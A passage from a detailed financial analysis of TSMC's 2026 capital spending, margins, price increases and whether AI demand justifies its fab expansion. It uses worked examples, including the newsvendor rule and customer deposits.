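That is about 5% of the $176 billion in revenue TSMC expects for 2026. The other $15.5 billion adds only about $1 billion a year in depreciation if it all goes to buildings with a 15-year life.

Some older depreciation ends at the same time. TSMC said in January that its capital spending had totaled $167 billion over the previous five years, $101 billion of it in the last three. That leaves $66 billion for 2021 and 2022, an average of $33 billion a year. Assuming the same split between tools and buildings, the tools from each of those two years account for about $5 billion of yearly depreciation, which ends when they turn five.

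If TSMC's capital spending were $62 billion every year, its annual depreciation on tools would reach $46.5 billion once five years' worth of tools were in use. That is 26% of 2026 revenue, so TSMC needs its sales to keep growing.

In 2026 they grew much faster than depreciation. TSMC forecast in January that depreciation would rise by a high-teens percentage, mainly because of 2 nm, while it now expects revenue to rise 44%. With an 18% increase, depreciation falls by almost a fifth as a share of revenue:

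1.18 ÷ 1.44 ≈ 0.82

### New lines at full use and at 70%

Depreciation is the same whether a line is busy or idle, so the margin on new lines depends heavily on how full they are. This hypothetical example assumes that the lines TSMC buys with its 2026 budget bring in $31 billion a year when full, half of what they cost. The running costs are also assumed.

| $ billion a year | Full | 70% full |
|---|---|---|
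| Revenue | 31.0 | 21.7 |
| Depreciation | 10.3 | 10.3 |
| Staff, maintenance and other fixed costs | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Materials and other costs that vary with output | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Gross profit | 14.6 | 6.2 |
| Gross margin | 47% | 29% |

A 30% drop in the new lines' output cuts their gross profit by more than half, but the effect on the whole company is modest as long as the older fabs stay full. If the older fabs repeated their 2026 results, TSMC's overall gross margin would be 63.6% with the new lines full and 62.4% with them at 70% of capacity.

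A slump in demand would probably hit the older fabs too. If every line ran at 70% of capacity, about 80% of costs were fixed, and TSMC didn't have to cut prices, its gross margin would fall to about 51%, below its long-term target of 56% or higher.

The tools on these lines are fully depreciated after five years. Without that $9.3 billion of depreciation, the lines' margin at full use would rise from 47% to 77% if prices held. According to TSMC, Huang said in April that margins on fully depreciated nodes are generally very high. Production at 3 nm began in late 2022, so its first tools will be fully depreciated around 2027.

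### Gross margin in 2026

TSMC explains each change in its gross margin on its earnings calls. The third-quarter result and the fourth-quarter forecast come from Wallstreetcn's transcript.

| Quarter of 2026 | TSMC's forecast | Result | Causes TSMC named |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 63–65% | 66.2% | Cost savings, fuller use of fabs and a favourable exchange rate raised it |
| Second | 65.5–67.5% | 67.7% | Cost savings and fuller use raised it; overseas fabs lowered it |
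| Third | 65–67% | 66.4% | The start of 2 nm production lowered it |
| Fourth | 65–67% | Not yet known | 2 nm and overseas fabs lower it; cost savings partly make up for them |

At the middle of the fourth-quarter forecast, the margin for the whole year would be about 66.5%.

Net profit rose 8.0% while revenue rose 17.6%, and the third-quarter dip explains only part of that gap. Operating profit rose by about 14%. Much of the remaining gap comes from a one-off second-quarter gain of NT$63 billion on TSMC's shares in Vanguard, another Taiwanese foundry.

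Compared with the third quarter of 2025, when TSMC reported 59.5%, the gross margin rose by 6.9 percentage points. The weaker Taiwan dollar helped, because it raised revenue but not the many costs that TSMC pays in Taiwan dollars. At the old exchange rate, every NT$100 of revenue would have been about NT$93.4. If all costs were in Taiwan dollars, the margin would then have been:

1 − 33.6 ÷ 93.4 ≈ 64.0%

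The currency therefore explains at most about 2.4 points of the increase, and less if TSMC pays some costs in US dollars.

Higher prices probably explain little of the long rise in margins before 2026. Huang said in January that price increases in the last few years had only been enough to cover inflation in tools, materials and wages. He credited fuller fabs, more wafers from the same tools and shifting work between nodes for the rise. Wei added that TSMC had raised productivity partly by using AI in its own fabs, and described a gain of 1% or 2% as free to the company.

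### The cost of starting 2 nm

A new node earns little at first because TSMC has to depreciate all the node's tools while output is low and the yield is still improving. In July, TSMC expected 2 nm to reduce its gross margin by 3 to 4 percentage points in the second half of 2026.

That forecast gives a rough idea of the margin on 2 nm itself. In the third quarter, 2 nm brought in 8% of wafer revenue, or about 7% of total revenue. If it lowered the company's margin by 3.5 points, the rest of the business earned 69.9%, and the margin on 2 nm was 50 points lower:

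3.5 ÷ 0.07 = 50

So 2 nm had a gross margin of about 20%. That figure would be about 27% if the reduction were 3 points and about 13% if it were 4 points.

TSMC expected the margin on 3 nm to reach the company average in the second half of 2026, more than three and a half years after production began. The average had risen in the meantime, which made it harder to reach. If 2 nm follows the same pattern, its margin will also take years to reach the average.

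TSMC will have only a short time without a new node lowering its margin, because volume production of A14 begins in 2028. Each new node also costs more to equip, so TSMC has to charge more per wafer to earn the same margin.

### Fabs outside Taiwan

Huang said in October that new overseas fabs would reduce the 2026 gross margin by nearly 2 percentage points. TSMC had forecast a reduction of 2 to 3 points for this early stage, and he attributed the smaller figure to the company's larger size and cost savings. He expects the reduction to grow to 3 to 4 points in the next few years as more American fabs start production.

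On 2026 revenue, 2 points of margin equal about $3.5 billion, and 3 to 4 points equal about $5.3–7.0 billion. The percentage lost to overseas costs could stay low even if the American fabs don't become any cheaper to run, because rapid growth in sales from Taiwan would spread those costs over more revenue.

Poor yields don't seem to be the cause, since Wei said in January that Arizona's defect density was almost equal to Taiwan's. He expects a large cluster of fabs in Arizona to lower costs, as one has in Taiwan.

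Government grants also reduce the difference. TSMC subtracts a grant for a building or tool from its cost before depreciating the asset. With a $1 billion grant towards $10 billion of tools, it would depreciate $9 billion, which would lower its depreciation expense by $200 million a year for five years.

### Price increases for 2026 and 2027

TSMC doesn't publish its prices or comment on reports about them. Huang has confirmed only that each new node costs more and that the average price per wafer will keep rising. Only press reports give the size of the increases, and most of them rely on unnamed sources.

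Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly raise quotes on advanced process nodes* described planned price increases of up to 10% for 2026, which it estimated could bring in an extra $9 billion. In June 2026, the publication Culpium reported that increases of 5–10% on 7 nm and newer nodes had already started, according to Wccftech's *TSMC Follows Samsung and SK Hynix Into Price Surge*. TechNews reported that customers had expected a rise only at 3 nm.

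In July, Reuters cited a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC would raise base prices by 5–10% at the start of 2027, depending on the customer and product, after talks that ended that month. The increases would also cover older nodes, and Nikkei's sources attributed them to the rising cost of materials, tools and overseas fabs. Culpium and Nikkei may be describing the same increase with different starting dates, so adding the two together could count it twice.

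Customers who want more than they first ordered may pay much more. Shilov (2026), in *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services*, reported an extra charge of 10–15% on additional HPC capacity. Suppose a customer planned to buy 100 wafers and now wants 120. If it pays 10% more for the first 100 and 25% more for the other 20, its average price rises by 12.5%:

(100 × 1.10 + 20 × 1.25) ÷ 120 = 1.125

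In November, Taiwanese chip designers were receiving notices of price increases from 10% to more than 20%, according to TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026). The notices came from other foundries as well as TSMC, so they don't contradict Nikkei's figures. TrendForce expects the sharpest increases for 8-inch wafers, an older and smaller size that brings TSMC little of its revenue.

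Raising prices by 5–10% across all of TSMC's products would lift a gross margin of 66.5% by 1.6 to 3 points if costs stayed the same. Culpium's guess that increases on the advanced nodes alone would add about 2 points is therefore plausible, but only if those increases are near 10%. Either gain could offset the extra 1 to 2 points that TSMC expects to lose to overseas fabs. But costs are rising, since TSMC is already paying more for tools.

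TSMC may be tightening its payment terms too. TechSpot, citing a Chinese technology site, reported that TSMC sets a credit limit for each customer and wants cash for any amount above that limit. The site relied on unnamed industry sources, so the evidence is weak. If the report is right, TSMC would be shifting more of the risk of nonpayment to its customers.

### Why customers pay

Based on Epoch AI's figures, a 10% increase in wafer prices raises the component costs of an AI accelerator by only about 1.4%, because the processor dies are a small part of those costs. A customer that refused to pay the higher price could lose the sale of the whole accelerator, including its expensive memory.

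A newer node can also be worth its higher price. Wei acknowledged in January that the cost per transistor may be rising, but argued that performance was improving faster. Where electricity is limited, more efficient chips let a data centre's owner sell more computing.

Makers of cheap chips have much less room to absorb the price increases. TechSpot reported that design firms' gross margins could fall by 4 to 5 percentage points if they can't pass the increases on. A firm that spends 40% of its revenue on wafers would lose about that much if wafer prices rose 10–12%. Some firms are prepared to drop products or leave markets. TrendForce said Apple could be among the customers hit hardest, and phone buyers may end up paying part of the increase.

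### What limits TSMC's prices

Demand is far above supply, so TSMC could probably charge more than it does, but it calls its pricing "strategic, not opportunistic". Memory makers have raised their prices, and Wei joked in July that he was jealous of one company's 86% gross margin. But he said customers couldn't survive sudden price increases of four or five times, and that TSMC wanted them to succeed and to trust it.

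This restraint also serves TSMC's interests. Wei estimates that a customer needs about five years to learn a foundry's technology, design a chip for it and reach high output. TSMC can therefore raise prices now without losing many orders in the next year or two. But customers are already choosing a foundry for the chips they will sell around 2030, and a sudden price increase would give them a reason to invest in Samsung or Intel.

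A low wafer price alone isn't enough to win such customers. In a hypothetical comparison, TSMC charges $20,000 for a wafer with room for 60 large dies, and 80% of them work. A rival charges $16,000, but only 55% of its dies work:

| Foundry | Wafer price | Working dies | Cost per working die |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | $20,000 | 48 | $417 |
| TSMC after a 10% increase | $22,000 | 48 | $458 |
| Rival with a 55% yield | $16,000 | 33 | $485 |
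| Rival with a 70% yield | $16,000 | 42 | $381 |

With the lower yield, the rival is more expensive even after TSMC's increase. At a 70% yield it is clearly cheaper, although the customer would still have to pay for a new design. TSMC's power over prices therefore depends heavily on how well its rivals' newest nodes work.

Samsung and Intel both have money for improvements. Samsung is earning huge profits from memory, and Intel has strong support from the US government. Wei calls Intel a "formidable" competitor but says that money can't shorten the years of preparation.

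Higher prices at TSMC could also help Intel by giving it room to raise its own. Li (2026), in *TSMC raises 2027 chip prices, giving Intel fresh pricing room*, reported discussion of whether Intel and other chip companies would gain more freedom to adjust their prices. If Intel raised its prices too, customers would have less reason to leave TSMC in the short run, but Intel would have more money to spend on catching up.

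For now, TSMC's capacity shortage probably pushes more customers towards rivals than its prices do. A customer that can't get enough wafers from TSMC may try Samsung even if each working chip costs more there. In April, a JPMorgan analyst suggested that tight capacity was the main reason some customers were looking elsewhere, and Wei replied that TSMC was building new fabs to meet their demand.

TSMC welcomes competition in packaging. Its lines are so full that they limit customers' growth, so Wei hopes Intel's EMIB method succeeds. A customer that has Intel package its chips can still buy the wafers from TSMC.

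## Whether the demand justifies the investment

TSMC justifies its spending by pointing to demand for AI. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

1. Cloud companies and AI developers will keep buying more chips.
2. The orders and forecasts they give TSMC reflect chips they really need.
3. The demand will last until the new fabs open, and for several years after that.

If all three are true, the new fabs will be busy enough to pay for themselves. The evidence is good for 2027 but weaker for later years, when TSMC will need customers for most of the capacity it is paying for now.

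### What the cloud companies plan to spend

Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft are the largest buyers of AI data centres. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, collected their forecasts of capital spending for 2026:

| Company | January | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200bn | $220bn | $220bn |
| Alphabet | $175–185bn | $195–205bn | $195–205bn |
| Meta | $115–135bn | $130–145bn | $135–145bn |
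| Microsoft | Over $140bn (estimate) | $175bn | $170bn |
| Total | Over $640bn | $720–745bn | $720–740bn |

The total rose by about 14% between January and October, almost the same as the 15% increase in TSMC's budget. Some of the money is unrelated to AI, since Amazon's figure also covers its retail business.

The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald notes that the quarter's spending equals 84% of their 2024 total, which makes that total about $250 billion. Their spending has therefore almost tripled in two years.

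The October forecasts imply little further growth in spending this year. The companies had spent over $515 billion by the end of September, which leaves at most $205–225 billion for the fourth quarter. Spending would then range from slightly below the third quarter's level to 7% above it, after a 22% rise in the third quarter. One flat quarter would be weak evidence of a slowdown, but TSMC's plans depend on spending that keeps rising for years.

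Microsoft blamed its $5 billion cut on other firms delivering data centre capacity late, so the cut doesn't point to weaker demand. Late data centres can still delay chip purchases, though.

### Whether the buyers can afford it

In January, an analyst asked C.C. Wei about fears of an AI bubble. According to TSMC's transcript, Wei said he was also "very nervous", because careless spending on this scale would be a disaster for TSMC. He had spent three or four months talking to customers and all the cloud companies, who showed him evidence that AI was helping their businesses. He also checked their finances and concluded that they were "very rich".

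The cloud companies' finances looked weaker by October. TMTPost's *谷歌暴跌、亚马逊失血、微软发债* (2026) reported that their order books reached into 2028 but their free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capital spending) had turned negative. Chittum's *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (2026) also found strong demand for AI and enormous spending in the results of Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon.

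A profitable company can live with negative free cash flow for a while by borrowing or using its savings. But the gap can grow quickly. Suppose a cloud company brings in $150 billion and spends $170 billion, so it needs another $20 billion. If its cash from operations grows by 15% the next year and its capital spending by 30%, it needs $48.5 billion:

170 × 1.30 − 150 × 1.15 = 48.5

Spending can't keep growing faster than income for many years, so either AI has to bring in much more money or spending has to grow more slowly.

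Full order books help cloud companies only if their customers can pay, and some of their largest customers are AI developers, which rely heavily on investors' money. In July, an analyst pointed out that TSMC's direct customers were investing in AI demand and helping to finance it. If a chip designer invests $10 billion in an AI developer that spends the money on the designer's chips, TSMC's wafer sales are real, but its own customer has funded part of the demand. Wei replied that TSMC doesn't make such arrangements, according to TSMC. TSMC therefore wouldn't lose money on the investments themselves, but it could still lose orders if they stopped.

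### How investors reacted

Investors were already worried about the spending. After the third-quarter results, shares in the big technology companies that spent heavily fell, while shares in those that spent less rose, according to *AI绑架美股七姐妹* (金, 2026). The fastest-growing company's shares fell the most.

Analysts raised similar worries with TSMC. According to Wallstreetcn's transcript of the October call, one listed recent funding problems among the limits that could leave the supply chain with too much capacity.

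Lower share prices don't directly limit TSMC, which pays for its fabs from its own cash flow, but they could affect it through its customers. If shareholders keep selling shares in companies that spend heavily, executives may plan smaller budgets for 2027 and 2028, and lenders may ask for higher interest.

The wafers behind TSMC's record October revenue had entered its fabs by about July, so that revenue doesn't show whether these worries are justified. The board's approval of almost $41 billion in November is better evidence that TSMC hadn't changed its plans. On 4 December, during a visit by President Trump, Wei announced another $100 billion for Arizona, which raises the potential total there to $365 billion (Stimson, 2026, *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment*). Like the $100 billion that TSMC added in July, this is weak evidence of what it will spend in the next few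 years.

### Why orders can exceed real demand

In a shortage, buyers have a reason to order more than they need. Suppose three chip designers each need 100 wafers a month, but the foundry can make only 240. If it fills the same share of every order, each designer gets 80. If one designer orders 125 while the others still order 100, it gets about 92. If all three order 125, each gets 80 again, but the foundry now has orders for 375 wafers instead of 300.

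If the foundry expands to 375 wafers, it will not need a fifth of its capacity. The extra orders can also disappear suddenly, because designers cancel them once supply catches up. Designers that have built up stocks then order less than they need until the stocks run out.

A buyer may place the same order with two suppliers and cancel whichever is slower, which is often called double ordering. This is difficult with advanced chips because designers can't easily move them between foundries, but customers can still order too much from TSMC.

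Customers' forecasts can also add up to more than total demand even when every customer is honest. Suppose cloud companies will buy 10 million accelerators, and three designers expect to win 60%, 30% and 30% of the market. Each forecast is believable on its own, but together they come to 12 million. Wei said in July that he believed every customer told him the truth, but that "all the truth together is not a truth", because chief executives have to be aggressive. TSMC therefore makes its own estimate, which Wei admitted might be wrong.

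### How TSMC checks demand

TSMC checks its customers' forecasts against the plans of the cloud companies that will buy the finished chips. These checks became more direct during 2026:

- In January, Wei said TSMC had looked at electricity supplies for data centres, including turbines and nuclear plants, and at supplies of server racks and cooling systems. One cloud company told him that it had started planning its power supply five or six years earlier, and that TSMC's chips were the bottleneck.
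- In July, he said TSMC was checking the location and progress of AI data centres, as well as their racks, to make sure its chips wouldn't go into storage.
- In October, he said TSMC had sent its own team to the United States to verify construction and power supplies. The reports so far were good, and the cloud companies were well prepared, according to Wallstreetcn's transcript.

Other evidence on construction is less encouraging. ServerNews' *TSMC направляет «разведчиков» в США* (2026) cited a June report that builders had started work on only half of the US data centres due to open in 2026. Most of the other half must be late, since a large data centre takes far longer than six months to build. Both accounts could be true if the delays mainly affect smaller developers and TSMC's team looked at the largest cloud companies, although Microsoft's cut shows that large companies have delays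 too.

Inventories are another way to test for excess orders. Nvidia's inventory would grow faster than its sales if it were buying more chips than it could sell, but it fell to 103 days' worth by mid-2026, according to MacroMicro (2026). TSMC's own inventory rose by about a week in the second quarter as it prepared to produce more 2 nm chips, then fell in the third. Accelerators could still be piling up at the cloud companies, but rising rental prices for older accelerators make that unlikely.

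TSMC's checks work best for chips it will deliver soon. Its staff can visit a data centre that will need accelerators next spring, but not one that a cloud company may decide to build in 2029. For later years TSMC depends mostly on what the cloud companies tell it. They have a reason to sound confident, because they lose business if TSMC builds too little, and TSMC bears most of the cost of any excess capacity.

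Suppliers disagree about how safe the expansion is. Wang reported in June that Bill Chiu of Gudeng considered AI demand "tangible", unlike demand in earlier technology bubbles, because a Gudeng subsidiary that helps assemble AI servers couldn't keep up with orders. Gudeng sells to TSMC, so it gains from the expansion. Foxconn's chairman, Young Liu, was more cautious in September, saying that everyone in the supply chain was under great pressure to expand and couldn't help worrying whether the investment would pay off, according to 凤凰网.

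### How long the demand has to last

The new 3 nm fabs open in 2027 and 2028, and TSMC depreciates their tools over five years. TSMC therefore needs customers for them into the early 2030s, not just strong demand in 2028.

In January, an analyst asked Wei whether the chip industry could have three, four or five good years in a row. Wei said he didn't know, although AI looked "endless" to him. In July, he said he expected very strong demand until 2029 or 2030, but wasn't sure whether it would dip before then.

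A dip in demand could be expensive even if Wei is right about the longer trend. If it came in 2028, TSMC would be opening two of its new 3 nm fabs and starting A14 production just as orders fell.

In October, Wei said TSMC was planning prudently for 2027 because expensive components and economic uncertainty were hurting consumer markets, but that its confidence in AI remained firm. Both can be true, since phones and PCs can sell badly while data centres buy every accelerator they can get. The warning is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because TSMC promised to be "prudent" in January, April and July too, and raised its 2026 revenue forecast on the following call each time.

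The current shortage gives TSMC some protection. In July, an analyst said that investors assumed demand for 3 nm and newer chips was 30–50% above what TSMC could supply, and asked whether the true gap was larger. Wei gave no number but called it "very big". If demand is 40% above supply, it can fall by 29% before any line has spare capacity:

1 − 1 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 0.29

This protection will shrink as new fabs open, and it is smaller than it looks if customers have overstated their needs.

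A rough calculation shows how much growth the expansion needs. Suppose TSMC spends $62 billion in 2026 and $75 billion in each of the next two years, or $212 billion in total. If a full fab brings in half its cost in revenue each year, the new capacity would add $106 billion a year. To keep both old and new fabs full, TSMC's revenue would have to rise from $176 billion in 2026 to $282 billion in about 2030, or 12–13% a year. If a full fab instead brought in its entire cost in revenue each year, filling the new fabs would take growth of about 22% a year.

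Both rates are far below the 44% that TSMC expects for 2026, so growth in AI spending could slow a lot without leaving the fabs empty. But if AI spending stopped growing, TSMC couldn't fill them unless demand from phones, cars or other markets grew much faster than it does now.

### The expansion of 2021–2023

TSMC has invested heavily in anticipation of demand before. In 2021 it planned to spend $100 billion over three years, when the pandemic had caused a chip shortage and hopes for 5G phones were high. It budgeted $40–44 billion for 2022, but in October 2022 it cut that to about $36 billion. It attributed roughly half of the cut to late tool deliveries and half to a weaker outlook for demand.

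The totals that TSMC gave in January 2026 make it possible to check what it spent. It spent $167 billion from 2021 to 2025, of which $101 billion came in the last three years:

167 − 101 = $66 billion in 2021 and 2022

101 − 29.8 − 40.9 = $30.3 billion in 2023

66 + 30.3 = $96.3 billion from 2021 to 2023

TSMC therefore spent about 4% less than it had planned in 2021. The cut in 2022 slowed the expansion but didn't end it.

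The weaker outlook proved correct. TSMC's revenue fell by about 9% in US dollars in 2023, as customers used up chips they had stockpiled during the shortage. Sales then recovered, and by 2026 TSMC had too little capacity, even after an expansion that would probably have looked like a mistake in 2023.

This history supports TSMC's claim that it can adjust when demand weakens, but it also shows that demand can dip soon after a severe shortage. TSMC's $36 billion of capital spending in 2022 was almost half of that year's revenue, compared with 34–36% in 2026.

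But TSMC was also lucky. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a few weeks after the budget cut, and demand for AI chips later filled much of the capacity that TSMC had planned for other reasons. If AI demand disappoints in 2028, another new product may not arrive in time to replace it.

### The argument that TSMC builds too little

Ben Thompson made the opposite criticism in January 2026 in *TSMC Risk*, an article in his technology newsletter, Stratechery. He argued that TSMC caused the shortage by letting its capital spending fall in 2023 and 2024, just as cloud companies started spending heavily on AI. He called TSMC a brake on the whole AI industry.

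Thompson considers TSMC's caution rational, because a foundry's high fixed costs make idle fabs very expensive. But when TSMC builds less to avoid that risk, the cloud companies risk having too few chips and losing the revenue they could have earned with them. This loss is harder to see than an idle fab, and Thompson thinks it could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

He doesn't expect customers to change TSMC's mind with requests, because they would be asking it to take the risk back. He thinks only competition would change it, because TSMC would then permanently lose business if it built too little. He therefore wants cloud companies and chip designers to help make Samsung or Intel a real alternative, even though moving a chip to a new foundry is slow and risky.

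The figures support Thompson's account of the past, but the budget cuts explain only a small part of the shortage. If TSMC had kept spending $36 billion a year in 2023 and 2024, it would have invested about $12 billion more. Even if the extra capacity brought in as much revenue each year as it had cost, it would have added only about 7% to TSMC's 2026 sales. To prevent the shortage, TSMC would have had to increase its spending sharply in 2023, while its revenue was falling and before cloud companies had shown how much they would buy.

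Thompson also noted that the four cloud companies' spending will almost triple from 2024 to 2026, while TSMC's will roughly double. This comparison overstates the gap because TSMC makes only part of what the cloud companies buy. They also pay for land, buildings, power equipment and memory, and memory has become much more expensive.

TSMC has moved towards Thompson's position since he wrote. The budget he criticised was 32% above 2025 spending at its midpoint, and the current one is 52% above 2025 spending. By April, Thompson had partly changed his mind and thought TSMC now believed in AI demand, according to a third-party summary, Ray Data Co's *TSMC Earnings, New N3 Fabs, The Nvidia Ramp* (2026).

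Wei's answers about competition also changed during the year. In April, an analyst asked whether TSMC might spend more to stop customers from going elsewhere. According to TSMC, Wei replied that the company planned capacity to meet customers' demand, not because of competitors. In July, he said TSMC considered the competition "every time" it thought about business. In October, he said the company did not want to leave business to others and wanted to win every opportunity it could.

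These answers fit Thompson's prediction that competition would make TSMC bolder, but they don't prove it. Demand rose over the same months, so TSMC would probably have raised its budget anyway. Wei's simpler reply to the charge of building too little is that a new fab takes two to three years. In June, he told reporters that TSMC was "trying not to become the bottleneck", according to the Taipei Times, but no fab it started then could produce many wafers before 2028.

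### The newsvendor rule

TSMC and its customers can agree on how likely each level of demand is and still disagree about how much to build. The newsvendor rule, a standard result in operations research, explains why. It is named after a newspaper seller who has to decide in the morning how many copies to buy, risking missed sales if the order is too small and unsold copies if it is too large.

The rule uses two losses. Cu is the loss for each unit the seller is short, and Co is the loss for each unit left over. The best choice is to keep adding units until the chance that demand is fully met reaches:

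Cu ÷ (Cu + Co)

With invented values, suppose a foundry loses 2 for each wafer it could have sold but can't make, and 1 for each wafer of capacity that stands idle. It should build until there is a 67% chance of meeting all demand:

2 ÷ (2 + 1) ≈ 0.67

At that point, one more unit of capacity has a one-third chance of earning 2 and a two-thirds chance of losing 1. The expected gain and loss are equal, so building more adds no expected profit.

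The foundry's customers lose money in a shortage too. If they lose another 7 for each missing wafer, the total loss is 9, and the best choice for the foundry and its customers together is a 90% chance:

9 ÷ (9 + 1) = 0.90

Suppose demand is equally likely to be anywhere from 100,000 to 200,000 wafers a month. Acting in its own interest, the foundry would build for 167,000. Counting its customers' losses too, it should build for 190,000, or 14% more. Thompson's complaint is about this gap. The foundry isn't making a mistake by building less, since most of the loss from a shortage falls on others.

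TSMC's real values are unknown, but the hypothetical new lines in the previous section give a result similar to that of the invented values. Over ten years, the lines would earn about $193 billion in gross profit if full or lose about $87 billion if idle, which gives 69%. Over the first five years, while TSMC is still depreciating the tools, the result is only 52%. A foundry that worries mainly about the next few years will therefore build less than one that expects to use its tools for a decade.

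Stronger competition raises Cu, the foundry's loss on each unit of demand it can't meet. If a customer that can't get wafers moves to Intel permanently, the foundry also loses the profit on future orders. If that raises its loss from 2 to 4, it should build enough capacity for an 80% chance of meeting demand. Higher prices also raise Cu, because they shift some of the customers' profit to the foundry.

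The rule is simpler than TSMC's real decision. It treats unused capacity like an unsold newspaper, which is worthless the next day, but a tool that stands idle in 2028 can still make chips in 2029. TSMC can also slow a project halfway through, as it did in 2022. Both reduce the cost of overbuilding. But nobody knows the true probabilities, and AI companies could all cut their orders at once.

### How prepayment changes the choice

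Customers can persuade a foundry to build more by taking on some of its risk. For example, they could pay a deposit for each unit of capacity they reserve. The deposit would count towards the price if they used the capacity, and the foundry would keep it if they didn't. This would reduce the foundry's loss on idle capacity without changing its profit on a sale.

| Deposit per unit | Foundry's loss if short (Cu) | Foundry's loss if idle (Co) | Chance of meeting demand | Wafers a month |
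|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | 67% | 167,000 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 0.50 | 80% | 180,000 |
| 0.78 | 2 | 0.22 | 90% | 190,000 |

A deposit of 0.78 leads the foundry to build as much as it would if it counted its customers' losses as its own. Customers should be willing to pay it. They just break even on the last unit built, with a 10% chance of gaining 7 and a 90% chance of losing 0.78, and they expect to gain on every earlier unit.

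The deposit reduces the foundry's loss on an idle fab only if the foundry keeps the money when a customer cancels. A refundable deposit would only help pay for tools, which would give TSMC little reason to build more because it already has plenty of cash.

A long-term contract that requires the customer to buy a minimum number of wafers works much like a deposit, as long as the customer can still pay in a slump. Such a contract with Microsoft is therefore worth more to TSMC than the same contract with an AI developer that depends on new investment each year.

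Such payments would also test whether customers really expect the demand they forecast. A designer that needs 100 wafers can order 125 and lose nothing if it can cancel the extra 25 for free, but with a deposit of 0.78 on each, cancelling them would lose it 19.5. Memory buyers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's production lines. Similar commitments to TSMC from cloud companies for 2029 and 2030 would be much stronger evidence of lasting demand than their forecasts.
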